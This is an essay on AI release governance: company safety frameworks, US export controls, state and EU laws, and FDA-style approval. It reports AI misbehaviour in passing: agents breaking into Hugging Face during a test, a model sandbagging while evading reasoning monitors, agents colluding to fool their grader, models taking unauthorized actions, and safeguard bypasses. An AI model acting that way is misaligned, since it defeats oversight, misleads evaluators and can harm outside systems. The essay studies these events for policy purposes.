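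The same update added a clause that lets OpenAI relax its own requirements if a rival releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards. Under *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI must rigorously confirm that the situation has changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, judge that it doesn't meaningfully raise the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's. *OpenAI may 'adjust' its safeguards if rivals release 'high-risk' AI* (2025) noted that critics were already accusing OpenAI of lowering its safety standards.

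The requirement to acknowledge the change publicly is a real protection, because relaxing the requirements quietly would breach the policy. The condition about overall risk is much weaker. Once a dangerous model is on the market, each additional one adds only a little risk, so five companies could each meet this condition and together increase the danger considerably. The last condition ties OpenAI's minimum to the least careful company, much as a new medical device only has to be as safe as its predicate.

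OpenAI also stopped tracking persuasion as a severe risk, saying persuasion did not fit its new criteria. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, finds this unconvincing because the framework's first version described a Critical model as one that could persuade almost anyone to act on a belief against their interests.

The framework relies heavily on automated tests, which OpenAI calls proxies for the dangers they represent. If a model scores below preset levels, the Safety Advisory Group may conclude that it is not dangerous without asking for more evidence. Expert testing and laboratory studies are mainly for when the group wants more. OpenAI explains that it now improves models too often to use slow methods for every evaluation. This switch to a surrogate endpoint is sound as long as the slower studies keep confirming that test scores track the dangers.

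The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July 2026 (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*). OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains.

### Google, Meta and xAI

Other developers had tied their requirements to their rivals before Anthropic's rewrite, so Williams and Freund's fear that others would follow Anthropic came somewhat late. In February 2025 Google DeepMind wrote in its Frontier Safety Framework that whether it adopted safeguards might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones. Meta's Frontier AI Framework, published the same month, based its limits on catastrophes that a model would "uniquely enable", so a dangerous capability that people could already get elsewhere might not count.

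Elon Musk's company xAI missed its own May 2025 deadline for a finished framework, which it published in August. One of the framework's conditions for releasing a model was that the model lie in fewer than half the cases on a test of honesty, a limit that may rule out almost no models.

The system cards of several models in 2025 came out late or not at all. In March, Google opened Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public in what it regarded as an experimental release, and it published the model card, the equivalent document, about three weeks later. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April without a system card, saying that it was not a frontier model. xAI released Grok 4 in July and published its card six weeks later. A late card may describe tests that the company did on time, but outsiders can't check this, and they can't object before the release.

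### Tests that models pass too easily

Anthropic (2026) explained in its announcement of version 3.0 that its models now pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the tests no longer support a strong argument that the risk is low. Passing them doesn't prove that the risk is high either, because answering the questions is different from making a weapon. The company supported a large trial of people doing laboratory work, but the results were ambiguous, and such trials take so long that stronger models are available before they end.

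Anthropic says it applied the stricter safeguards when it could not rule out a danger. Under drug law, missing evidence has likewise counted against the product since 1962.

Anthropic was less cautious about automated AI research, where it dropped a requirement just as its models were getting close to triggering it. Under the old policy, if a model could fully do the job of an entry-level researcher at Anthropic, the company had to make a written case that it had dealt with the risk of the model pursuing harmful goals of its own. On February 10, 2026, Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed this threshold, but said that ruling it out was becoming difficult and more subjective than it would like. Two weeks later, version 3.0 of the policy removed the threshold and kept only a much higher one, a doubling of the speed of AI progress. Anthropic did still publish a report on the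 risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6, as it had promised earlier.

OpenAI had a similar problem testing models' ability to carry out cyberattacks. Its GPT-6 Astra model scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI suspected that the model had seen some of the answers in training, so it built a new test from 20 recent flaws in the software that runs web pages in Google's Chrome browser. During that test, Astra found and used two previously unknown flaws.

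OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published on September 1, 2026, declared that Astra was the company's first model to reach its Critical level. This is some evidence against the argument that companies avoid declaring a threshold reached when doing so would restrict them, because OpenAI's framework required it to halt development of such a model until it had specified adequate safeguards. But OpenAI was under unusual scrutiny at the time, after its agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity test in July.

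A model can also do badly on a test deliberately. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra, when told to underperform without being caught, could evade the systems that monitor its written reasoning. OpenAI found this only after instructing the model to do it, and Astra broke security rules less often than its predecessor. Still, a low score on a test of dangerous abilities is weaker evidence than it used to be. Anthropic's August Risk Report lists a related limitation, that its models may recognize tests more often than the company believes.

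### How much shorter testing costs

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving staff and outside groups days to test new models, compared with months previously. One person who had tested the earlier GPT-4 said that testers found some of its dangerous abilities only two months into testing. OpenAI replied that it had made its testing more efficient, partly through automation.

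Some effects of shorter testing are easy to calculate. If a model's safeguards fail with probability p on each try, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent tests is (1 − p)ⁿ. This equals 5% when p is roughly 3/n, so testers who see no failures in n tests can be 95% confident that the true failure rate is below about 3/n.

The table assumes 100 tests a day and no failures. The last column gives the chance that testers would miss a fault that appears once in 1,000 tries.

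| Days of testing | Tests | Failure rate could be as high as | Chance of missing a 1-in-1,000 fault |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 500 | 0.6% | 61% |
| 10 | 1,000 | 0.3% | 37% |
| 30 | 3,000 | 0.1% | 5% |

If 10,000 people tried to misuse the model once each, a failure rate of 0.6% would mean 60 successes, compared with 10 at 0.1%.

OpenAI's reply is strong here, because the bound depends on the number of tests, not the number of days. A company that automates its testing and runs 600 tests a day gets the 30-day result in five days. But the formula holds only if the tests are independent and resemble what attackers will do. Testers learn little more from 600 versions of the same trick than from one, and real attackers search for the weakest point instead of trying things at random. Automation also doesn't speed up laboratory trials or give human experts time to think of attacks that nobody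 has written a test for.

OpenAI built a simulation of the conditions that had led its agents to attack Hugging Face. The older GPT-5.6 Sol tried to break into the surrounding systems in 56% of runs, and Astra never did. That is a large improvement, but it doesn't show that Astra's true rate is zero. If there were 300 runs, for example, the rate could still be as high as 1%. At that rate, a company running thousands of agents would see dozens of attempts.

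### Models that companies held back

In April 2026 Anthropic decided not to sell its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, to the public, citing a leap in its hacking ability. It gave the model to selected organizations through a program called Project Glasswing so that they could secure their software. *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), a review of the public evidence by the research group Epoch AI, found a real jump in the ability to exploit flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend, but an unclear practical gain in finding them. On June 9 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, for general use, with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model. Defenders therefore had a head start of about two months.

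The Responsible Scaling Policy's thresholds did not require this. The earlier policy had listed cyberattacks as a danger under assessment, but version 3.0 removed that listing. When Anthropic's leaders made the company's most prominent decision to hold back, its policy no longer covered the risk that concerned them.

OpenAI also paused training of its latest models for two weeks after the Hugging Face attack, and held its largest planned run for longer, according to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). It began monitoring its models much more closely, which adds about 20% to the computing cost of the work it monitors. On August 7 it determined that Astra might be Critical, its highest danger level. It restarted the large run on August 28 and released Astra on September 3, with the model's strongest hacking abilities limited to approved users. OpenAI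 admits that the limits will block some legitimate defensive work, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). The release came less than four weeks after the August 7 determination, which is quick for a company's first model at that level. In its 2025 framework, OpenAI expected to update the framework before any model got that far, but on August 18 it still described the update as future work.

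Anthropic paused some training after its models took unauthorized actions during tests, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026). Starting in April, it had also moved about 150 product engineers to security work, Fortune (2026) reported. On November 30, chief executive Dario Amodei announced that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up (Eadicicco, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, 2026). The company also delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, according to a TechCrunch report quoted in Slashdot's *Anthropic Delays Its Next AI Model* (2026).

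Nine months earlier, Anthropic had given up its promise to pause because pausing alone might do harm. Now it had paused alone, and *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reported that its shares rose on the news. One short pause by a leading company is a weak test of the collective action argument, which is about companies falling far behind, but it does suggest that Anthropic could have kept a promise to make short pauses. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) still calls stopping AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" and argues for slowing down.

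### Erosion or justified change?

The companies do best on openness, one of the four tests for telling justified loosening from erosion. Anthropic publishes every version of its policy with the changes marked, and OpenAI published its clause about rivals before it had any reason to use it. Shorter testing was the least open change. OpenAI did not announce it, and the public learned of it from people who spoke to a newspaper. It comes closest to erosion because nobody outside the company could see the decision and object to it.

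Most of what AI companies have learned is a reason to require more evidence. Their models pass the easy tests, can sometimes hide what they can do, and have attacked real systems. Anthropic's case for dropping its promise depends on a judgment about what rivals will do and a weighing of the downsides, not on its models being safer than it had thought. That could justify the change, but only if the prediction about rivals is right. OpenAI could defend its automated tests by publishing data it probably has on how often slower expert studies had contradicted them.

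Companies publish the missing evidence later, in Risk Reports and delayed system cards, but often after people have been using the model for weeks. By the time a laboratory trial of a model ends, the company may have replaced that model.

Whether a company can undo a release depends mostly on how it released the model. Anthropic and OpenAI run their models on computers they control, so they can restrict or withdraw one within hours, much faster than the FDA can withdraw a drug. Meta published the weights of its Llama models for anyone to download, and it cannot recall those copies.

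## What evidence do governments require before a frontier model is released?

At 5:21 p.m. on June 12, 2026, Anthropic received a US government order. In response, it switched off its two most capable models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, for every customer that night, three days after their release. Ten days before the order, President Trump had signed an executive order under which developers could choose whether to let the government test their models.

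### The June 2026 order

Work on the executive order began after Anthropic announced in April how good its Mythos model was at hacking. Ball and Frazier (2026), in *Kicking the Tires*, argued for a short government test because a developer learns what a new model can do weeks or months before the hospitals, banks and local governments that attackers might use it against. They proposed that companies lend such models to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a testing group in the Commerce Department, two or three weeks before release, so that officials could help likely targets prepare. They doubted that the president could legally force companies to take part, but expected companies to agree, since none would want to have skipped federal testing just before a wave of cyberattacks.

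An early draft of the order gave the government 90 days with each model. Fortune (2026) reported that Trump cancelled a signing event planned for May 21 because he disliked the text, and told reporters that he did not want to get in the way of the country's lead over China. He did not suggest that testers could manage with less time. The Brennan Center's *Trump’s Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) reports that David Sacks, a venture capitalist and former White House AI adviser, dropped his opposition once the period fell to 30 days.

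*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026) is the final text of the order Trump signed on June 2. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models count as "covered frontier models", using a classified benchmark of their hacking abilities. A developer can then give the government access for up to 30 days before sharing the model with other trusted partners, whom officials help choose. The order states that it does not authorize mandatory licensing or preclearance.

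The benchmark covers cyberattacks but not biological weapons. It determines only which models the government should examine, and the order sets no result that would make a model fit or unfit for release. It is as if the FDA had defined what counts as a drug without specifying what a drug trial must show. The order also doesn't specify what happens if the 30 days run out while officials and the developer still disagree.

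### Export controls on Fable and Mythos

The June 12 directive barred Anthropic from giving any foreign national access to the two models, including its own foreign employees. The company had no reliable way to check its customers' nationality, so it cut off everyone. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the letter gave no details of the security concern, and officials had supplied only "verbal evidence" that someone had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards.

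The evidence turned out to be a report from Amazon researchers. Anthropic says in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that the researchers had prompted the model to find several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. When Anthropic tried the same thing with other models, less capable ones, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws, and all eight models it tested could write the exploit.

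This is an argument about marginal risk, the risk a product adds beyond what people can already get elsewhere. If Anthropic's tests were sound, Fable 5 added almost none in this instance. But Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* describes a more serious failure, in which Amazon and five other companies found a workaround that unlocked the stronger model's full hacking abilities. Anthropic says that CAISI's researchers later tested the safeguards and found them extremely strong. That finding fits Anthropic's version better, but it too comes from Anthropic. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* pointed out that the government did not publish the order, its reasons or its legal basis when the directive arrived.

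According to Just Security, the most likely legal basis for the restrictions is a 2018 law that lets the Commerce Department privately inform a company that it needs an export license. The department had often used private letters to restrict sales of chip technology to China, but never on this scale. The law is an awkward fit for AI models. The Harvard Law Review notes that a Biden-era rule would have added model weights to the published list of controlled items, and that Trump's Commerce Department rescinded it in May 2025. The department restricted two models by private letter a year later.

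The department lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Anthropic had agreed, among other things, to detect and address security risks proactively, according to a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick that Reuters saw and DW described. The company had also trained a new filter that blocks the technique in the Amazon report more than 99% of the time, though it also blocks more harmless requests. The 99% figure is the closest thing to published evidence for letting the model return, but it comes from the company and covers only one technique, which everyone involved already knew about.

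A temporary halt may still have been reasonable, because the models were new and a narrow workaround can be the first sign of a broader one. But Anthropic had spent weeks before launch testing its safeguards with the US government and the UK's AI Security Institute, so officials could have raised objections before hundreds of millions of people had access.

### The limited release of GPT-5.6

On June 26 OpenAI released its GPT-5.6 models only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. The company said officials had asked for this, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, called it "bad news". OpenAI also said it did not believe such a process should become the long-term default, according to the risk-analysis firm RANE (2026). The government cleared a broad launch on July 8.

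Less is known about this decision than about Anthropic's. Neither OpenAI nor the government published a test result to explain why GPT-5.6 was too risky for the public in June but acceptable twelve days later. De Mooy (2026) writes in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* that about 100 organizations had early access and that nobody has published the criteria for choosing them. The delay gave those organizations a head start on fixing their software. That may have been its whole purpose, in which case the government was never asking for evidence that the model was safe.

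The administration finished its testing framework in early August and declined to publish it. In October, Conner (2026) still could not say in *The Many Open Questions* which models the framework covered. De Mooy cites a report that the administration told CAISI in June to stop publishing its model assessments.

### Critics on the left and right

Both camps describe the result as licensing without a licensing law. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the left-leaning Center for American Progress, accepts that a government may sometimes need to restrict a dangerous model and that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate. It objects that the president can act alone and in secret, so he could favor companies he likes or give one political party early access before an election.

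Anthropic's history with the administration makes this worry more than hypothetical. In February the Defense Department labeled the company a "supply chain risk" after it refused to drop contract limits on using Claude for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. A federal judge found the label an unconstitutional abuse of power. The administration's allies deny that the dispute had anything to do with the export controls. A published standard would have let them prove this by showing that any company's model would have failed.

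On the right, *The White House's Approach to Frontier AI* (Londoño, 2026), from the libertarian Cato Institute, argues that the arrangement may be worse than an FDA for AI, an idea Cato opposes. The FDA has to decide on technical grounds and give reasons, and a company can appeal. Nobody outside the government knows why it considered Fable 5 too dangerous in June but safe enough in July. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) likewise calls the voluntary program an involuntary preapproval regime.

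Londoño's comparison is somewhat generous to the FDA, because its officials have applied the "substantial evidence" standard very differently from one year to the next. But when the FDA rejects a drug, the company at least gets a letter explaining what was missing.

### The case for classified tests

Some secrecy is sensible, because publishing a detailed benchmark of hacking abilities could show attackers what to ask a model for and let developers train their models on the questions, which would make the scores meaningless. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* describes the benchmark as the foundation of any workable review, since it could measure when a model has crossed a dangerous threshold. The NSA also knows more than any company about how foreign governments attack computer systems. President Biden's 2023 order had required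 developers to report on safety tests, but Trump revoked it on taking office.

De Mooy accepts all this but objects that a test's pass mark can be public while its questions stay secret. For decades, American export rules stated which encryption key lengths required a license, even though the government's code-breaking methods were classified. De Mooy would have the government publish which abilities trigger a review, how long a review can last, and yearly figures on the number and results of its reviews. If a review passed the time limit, the developer could release the model unless officials invoked a specific legal power.

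Release by default would be a weak point in this plan, as it was in American drug law before 1962. But if officials can block a release indefinitely, they can use slow testing to refuse it without giving a reason.

Between January 2025 and July 2026, the federal government went from asking developers for nothing to stopping one release and slowing another. Its requirements became much stricter, but nobody outside the government can say what evidence would meet them, so developers cannot plan the right tests. Officials also have no published rule to defend against political pressure, whereas the FDA had its two-month rule for COVID-19 vaccines. If officials gave in and cleared a model next year on half the evidence they wanted in 2026, the public record would not show the change.

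### The White House accord

On September 29, 2026, Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's name for AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of control. Each company monitors its models for dangerous abilities and unintended hacking, an internal team checks that the monitoring works, an outside auditor or evaluator checks it too, and an independent committee of the board receives their reports.

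The accord creates no legal duty. Trump called it "morally binding" and praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing". Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the accord "a start" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*).

On December 3 the White House announced that each company is to form its internal team, hire its auditor and announce a plan for its controls by December 31, and to have minimum internal standards for those controls by January 31, 2027. The companies "will aim" to hold a board committee meeting on compliance by the same January date, as quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing.

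The companies are therefore due to hire auditors a month before the standards have to exist. Each company writes its own standards, so an auditor could truthfully report that a company meets them even if they are low. The accord also doesn't say that a bad report should delay a release.

Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, notes that three questions remain open: who may act as an auditor, what independence means and how to handle conflicts of interest. A firm could help design a company's controls and then be paid to assess them. Desai's assessment firm would profit from stricter rules, but the same concern arose at Boeing, whose own employees checked its aircraft for the FAA. Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), by another auditor, adds that without rules, careless auditors undercut careful ones. A company that wants a cheap, quick and favorable report will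 then be able to find one.

### Binding laws in California, New York and Europe

California's Senate Bill 53 has applied since January 2026. It covers developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and most of its requirements apply to those with revenue above $500 million a year. These larger developers must publish a safety framework and follow it. When they release a new model, they must also publish a summary of how they assessed its catastrophic risks and how much outside evaluators were involved.

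SB 53 requires disclosure, but it does not require any official to find a model safe. A company can comply by following a framework that requires little. It can also weaken its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. The law therefore makes erosion much easier to see but does not prevent it.

An earlier California bill, SB 1047, went further. It would have required yearly outside audits and barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed it, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024.

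New York followed a similar path with the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act. The version that legislators passed in June 2025 also banned releases that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Technology companies and investors lobbied against it. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December on condition that legislators amend it to resemble SB 53. The amendments removed the ban and cut the largest fines from $30 million to $3 million. The law takes effect in January 2027. Neither state's ban ever took effect, so no existing requirement eroded, but both states dropped the standard that a developer could fail.

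The two state laws may not last either. In December 2025 Trump signed an order aimed at overriding state AI laws, and the law firm Lathrop GPM describes the June order as building on the December one.

The European Union's AI Act requires more. Since August 2025, developers of the most capable general-purpose models have had to test them, assess and reduce "systemic" risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents. The Act presumes that a model belongs to this group if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold. De Mooy warns that any such threshold is only a rough screen, because more efficient training can produce a more dangerous model with less computing.

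A voluntary code of practice explains how to comply. Companies that sign its safety chapter must send the EU's AI Office a report on each model by the time it goes on sale, explaining why they consider the remaining risks acceptable. This report is closer to a drug application than anything in American law, since the company has to argue for safety as well as describe its tests. But the company sets its own criteria for acceptable risk and can launch the model without the AI Office's agreement. Signatories must normally use independent evaluators, except for a model that is at least as safe as one already assessed. As with predicates for medical devices, this exception could let a chain of similar models through with little new testing.

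| Law | Applies from | What the developer must do | Official approval before release | Largest fine |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| California SB 53 | January 2026 | Publish and follow its own framework, and report on each new model | No | $1 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act | January 2027 | Much the same as in California | No | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations |
| EU AI Act | August 2025, with fines from August 2026 | Test the model, and assess and reduce its risks | No | 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |

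The EU's code came out in July 2025, two months late and three weeks before the duties began. Meta refused to sign, and xAI signed only the safety chapter. That month more than 40 European companies asked for a two-year pause in the Act. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying the rules for "high-risk" uses, such as software that screens job applicants, from August 2026 to as late as December 2027, partly because the technical standards were not ready. The proposal did not change the timetable for frontier models. The Commission has been able to fine their developers since August 2026, and can order them to restrict a model or withdraw it from the European market.

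## Which safeguards from other fields could govern the release of frontier AI?

The laws in California, New York and the EU let a developer release a model without official approval, but a drug company needs approval to sell a new medicine. *Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal to require approval for AI, lists the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic among those who had publicly supported the idea. *An FDA for AI?* (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024) calls such a system approval regulation. A company must test its product, and the regulator uses the results to decide whether the company may sell it. Because the regulator can refuse approval, it can dictate the tests. Carpenter, the political scientist who studied the FDA's deadlines, doubts that the system would transfer easily to AI.

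### Where the comparison with medicines is weak

A drug stays the same molecule after approval, but an AI model can change in ways that affect its safety when its developer updates it, other companies train it further on their own data, or programmers connect it to tools. A regulator who tested the original would know little about these versions. Reports from thousands of patients can be combined because the patients all took the same drug, but reports about a model may concern many different versions.

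Drug regulators also know roughly what to look for. Many drugs strain the liver, for example, and researchers have established ways to measure the damage and estimate how likely it is. Experts can name some of the dangers of AI but cannot reliably estimate their probability, and there may be others that nobody has thought of. Carpenter and Ezell compare red teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its weaknesses, to the stress tests that regulators ran on financial institutions before the 2008 crisis. Those tests did not include a severe enough fall in house prices, and testers of AI models can miss a danger in the same way.

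A bad drug mainly harms the patients who take it, but a model can harm people who never used it, for example through a cyberattack or an epidemic. A country's strict rules therefore do little to protect it if developers elsewhere release equally dangerous models. Models can also be dangerous before release. A failed drug can be shelved, but thieves can copy a model that its developer decided not to sell, and OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during an internal test.

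Once a developer publishes a model's weights, nobody can recall the copies. Unlike a pill, a model may also behave differently because someone is testing it. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026), investigators from METR and the research group Redwood Research reported that OpenAI's agents had worked together to fool the software grading them.

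Carpenter and Ezell conclude that the conditions for approval regulation may not exist yet but regulators and developers could create some of them. It already helps that few companies can afford to train a frontier model and that the firms that rent out computing power can notice very large training runs.

### A pass mark set before the results

*Certified Safe* proposes a procedure modeled on the FAA's type certificates for aircraft. A developer planning a training run above a set amount of computing would apply for permission to train, describing the model, its expected abilities and its security measures. While the model trained, the regulator would list the requirements for release, and the developer would plan an experiment for each one. The developer would run the experiments after training, and the regulator would check the results. A model that passed would get a card stating the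 conditions under which the developer could offer it.

The company and the regulator would agree on the pass mark before anyone saw the final scores, as the FDA did with COVID-19 vaccines. But nobody knows which score on a test of biological knowledge corresponds to a real danger. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) calls thresholds imperfect but necessary, and says policymakers should be able to replace the measure as well as the pass mark. That flexibility is sensible, but it also gives companies a respectable way to ask for a lower standard, so policymakers should publish their reason for each revision.

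The FAA's record is also weaker than *Certified Safe* suggests. The paper cites only two deaths in American commercial aviation since 2010, excluding the 346 people killed abroad on the 737 MAX, which the FAA had certified.

### Safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. It is meant to avoid the problem that a company can pass every item on a checklist and still have a dangerous product. Britain's nuclear industry formally introduced safety cases in 1965, and Anthropic and Google DeepMind have included them in their safety frameworks, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026).

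The developer of a frontier model might argue that the model cannot help a novice make a biological weapon, or that its filters would stop a novice from getting that help. The developer would have to show how the evidence supports each step of the argument, and a gap would count against release. On the night before the Challenger launch, by contrast, the engineers had to prove that the booster would fail.

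Feakins and colleagues worry about "paper safety", in which a safety case merely confirms a decision the company has already made. They find that safety cases for AI mostly appear at the end of development and rely on tests having found nothing wrong. They point out that aircraft engines are safe because engineers made careful decisions throughout the design, not because test planes happened not to crash. They want developers to start the safety case when they start designing a system and update it until they retire the system.

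Rushing a release makes it more likely that a system will be safe only on paper. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) argues that nobody can justify a release without understanding the system and the argument for its safety, and lists the pressure to release quickly as one reason this understanding is hard to achieve. An executive with two days to read a long safety case will probably have to trust whoever wrote it.

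Developers could also move toward approval gradually. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) describes a sequence in which companies first share the results of their own tests, independent testers later run tests too, and regulators could eventually decide whether to authorize a release.

The AI Now Institute wants evidence of benefit, but this is harder to get for a general-purpose model than for a drug, because the company selling the model seldom makes specific, testable claims.

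### Permission in stages, with an end date

Utah let an AI system prescribe acne treatment under supervision that loosens as it treats more patients. A developer can similarly offer a model to vetted users first, as OpenAI did with Astra's strongest hacking abilities. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) proposes making this kind of staged access systematic. It points out that companies' thresholds govern what a developer must do as a model gets stronger, but seldom who may use its abilities.

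If few problems appear in the first stage of a release, that is weak evidence about misuse, because vetted users are the least likely to attempt it. The first stage is better at revealing ordinary faults.

Permission could also expire. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, want each audit finding to list its assumptions and to lapse automatically when one of them stops being true, for example because the developer changed the model. Some companies are far from this. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scores one company's framework 0% for evaluation frequency because it doesn't specify how much time can pass, or how much computing can increase, before the company must repeat its tests.

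The EU's cancer drugs show how renewal can become routine once people depend on a product. A model that runs on its developer's computers may be easier to withdraw, because the developer can often move customers to an older one. An expiry date does nothing for a model whose weights anyone can download, so its developer should have to produce all the evidence before release, including tests of what people could do with the model after removing its safeguards.

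### Outside auditors

Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of audit. The first matches the best current practice. At the second, which they want the leading companies to reach soon, auditors see more confidential information and rely less on what the company tells them. At the fourth, auditors could rule out major deception by the company. The methods for the third and fourth levels do not exist yet.

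*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) proposes placing evaluators inside AI companies with access like an employee's. In March 2026 one METR employee spent three weeks attacking the systems that Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents, and found several previously unknown weaknesses. After the Hugging Face break-in, investigators from METR and Redwood Research worked at OpenAI for six days, but they could not query the model involved. The heads of Anthropic and OpenAI have since committed to hosting such evaluators, and Anthropic's has promised a continuing arrangement.

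Charnock and colleagues want these evaluators to publish a detailed report at least every quarter. The company could remove sensitive information, but not findings just because it disliked them, and the evaluators would disclose whether the missing parts mattered to their conclusions. These terms are much firmer than those the White House accord sets for its auditors. Illinois' SB 315, which they also describe, requires large developers to have a third party audit their compliance with the law every year.

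The weak point, as with the accord's auditors, is that companies pay for their own audits. Brundage and colleagues would require auditors to disclose financial ties and wait before taking jobs at companies they audited. They also want a body that can revoke an auditor's accreditation, like the board that oversees auditors of American public companies. Several of them work for organizations that evaluate or insure AI and could gain from such rules, so their concern about payment applies to those organizations too.

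### Buyers and insurers

The AI Now Institute describes doctors, insurers and whistleblowers as a second line of defense when the FDA's review is too lax, and finds few counterparts in AI. Brundage and colleagues suggest that governments could create a similar check by requiring audits of the AI they buy, especially for health care and defense.

This would help most with reliability. A hospital wants a model that gives accurate answers, but it has little reason to pay extra for one that refuses to help a stranger make a weapon. An insurer that covers harm to third parties does have a reason to care whether the model refuses.

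Trout (2025) argues in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* that a company too small to pay for the harm it might cause has too little reason to prevent it, and that insurers could reduce the risk of catastrophe by inspecting such companies, charging them more for poor safety, or refusing to cover them. But insurers have also underpriced policies to win customers and encouraged box-ticking. Trout, who works for a company that insures AI, therefore wants a law that requires only catastrophe insurance, and only from a few major developers, ideally through one specialized insurer that they own together. A developer could not meet the requirement by insuring itself through its own subsidiary.

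The potential losses may be too large for insurance to work as a safeguard. Anthropic warned in its stock market prospectus that losses from a catastrophic AI incident could exceed what insurers can cover, according to Sellers (2026) in *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*. An insurer never pays more than the policy's limit, so it has little reason to prevent losses above that limit. Insurers also seem to be withdrawing from AI, as Allen (2026) warns in *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*.

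### A public record of every test

If a developer can repeat an evaluation until the result looks good, readers learn little from the system card. A register like the one for drug trials would also record the failed attempts.

The AI Now Institute argues that producing information is one of the FDA's main achievements. The agency made companies investigate and document their drugs, and it publishes its own analyses, which sometimes contradict the companies'. Bommasani and colleagues want developers to disclose more about testing before release and want a system for reporting harms afterward.

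A register of AI tests could show each test's date, method and result while keeping the test questions secret. The main problem is that developers run automated tests constantly, and registering them all would bury the important ones. The register would work better if it covered only the tests that count toward a release decision. Someone would also have to read the entries, which regulators did not do with the EU's new trial register.

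### One release decision worked through

Suppose a company has built a model that could help people make biological weapons. It will run the model on its own computers and rely on filters to block requests for such help. Before testing starts, it publishes the rule below. The numbers are illustrative.

| Clause | What the rule requires | What a rival's launch might tempt the company to do |
| --- | --- | --- |
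| Threshold | Attackers get past the filters in fewer than 1 in 1,000 attempts | Replace the number with "no worse than the rival" |
| Minimum tests | 3,000 independent attempts with no success, at least half designed by outside testers | Stop early |
| Waiver | Only the board can waive a clause, by a recorded vote, after reading the outside testers' written opinion | Push the board to decide overnight |
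| Publication | On the day of a waiver, the company publishes the results so far, the vote, the reasons and the testers' opinion | Delay publication or leave out the numbers |
| Lapse | Permission ends after six months, or sooner if the company changes the model or filters; after a waiver, it ends after 30 days | Renew without new tests because customers depend on the model |
| Amendment | A change to the rule takes effect 60 days after publication | Rewrite the rule so that it needs no waiver |

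The minimum of 3,000 comes from the 3/n bound. If an attempt gets past the filters, the company must fix them and start again from zero. It must also publish the failed rounds, because filters that haven't improved can eventually pass by luck. If they still fail once in 1,000 tries, each round of 3,000 has a 5% chance of passing, and ten rounds have a 40% chance of at least one pass.

The company runs 300 attempts a day. On the fourth day, after 1,200 attempts without a success, a rival releases a similar model. The company can be 95% confident only that the failure rate is below 0.25%, two and a half times the threshold. Finishing the tests would take six more days.

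Losing six days would do most companies little harm, and knowing how much time they would lose makes the pressure easier to resist. Without the rule, executives would be weighing a visible loss of customers against a vague feeling that the tests were incomplete.

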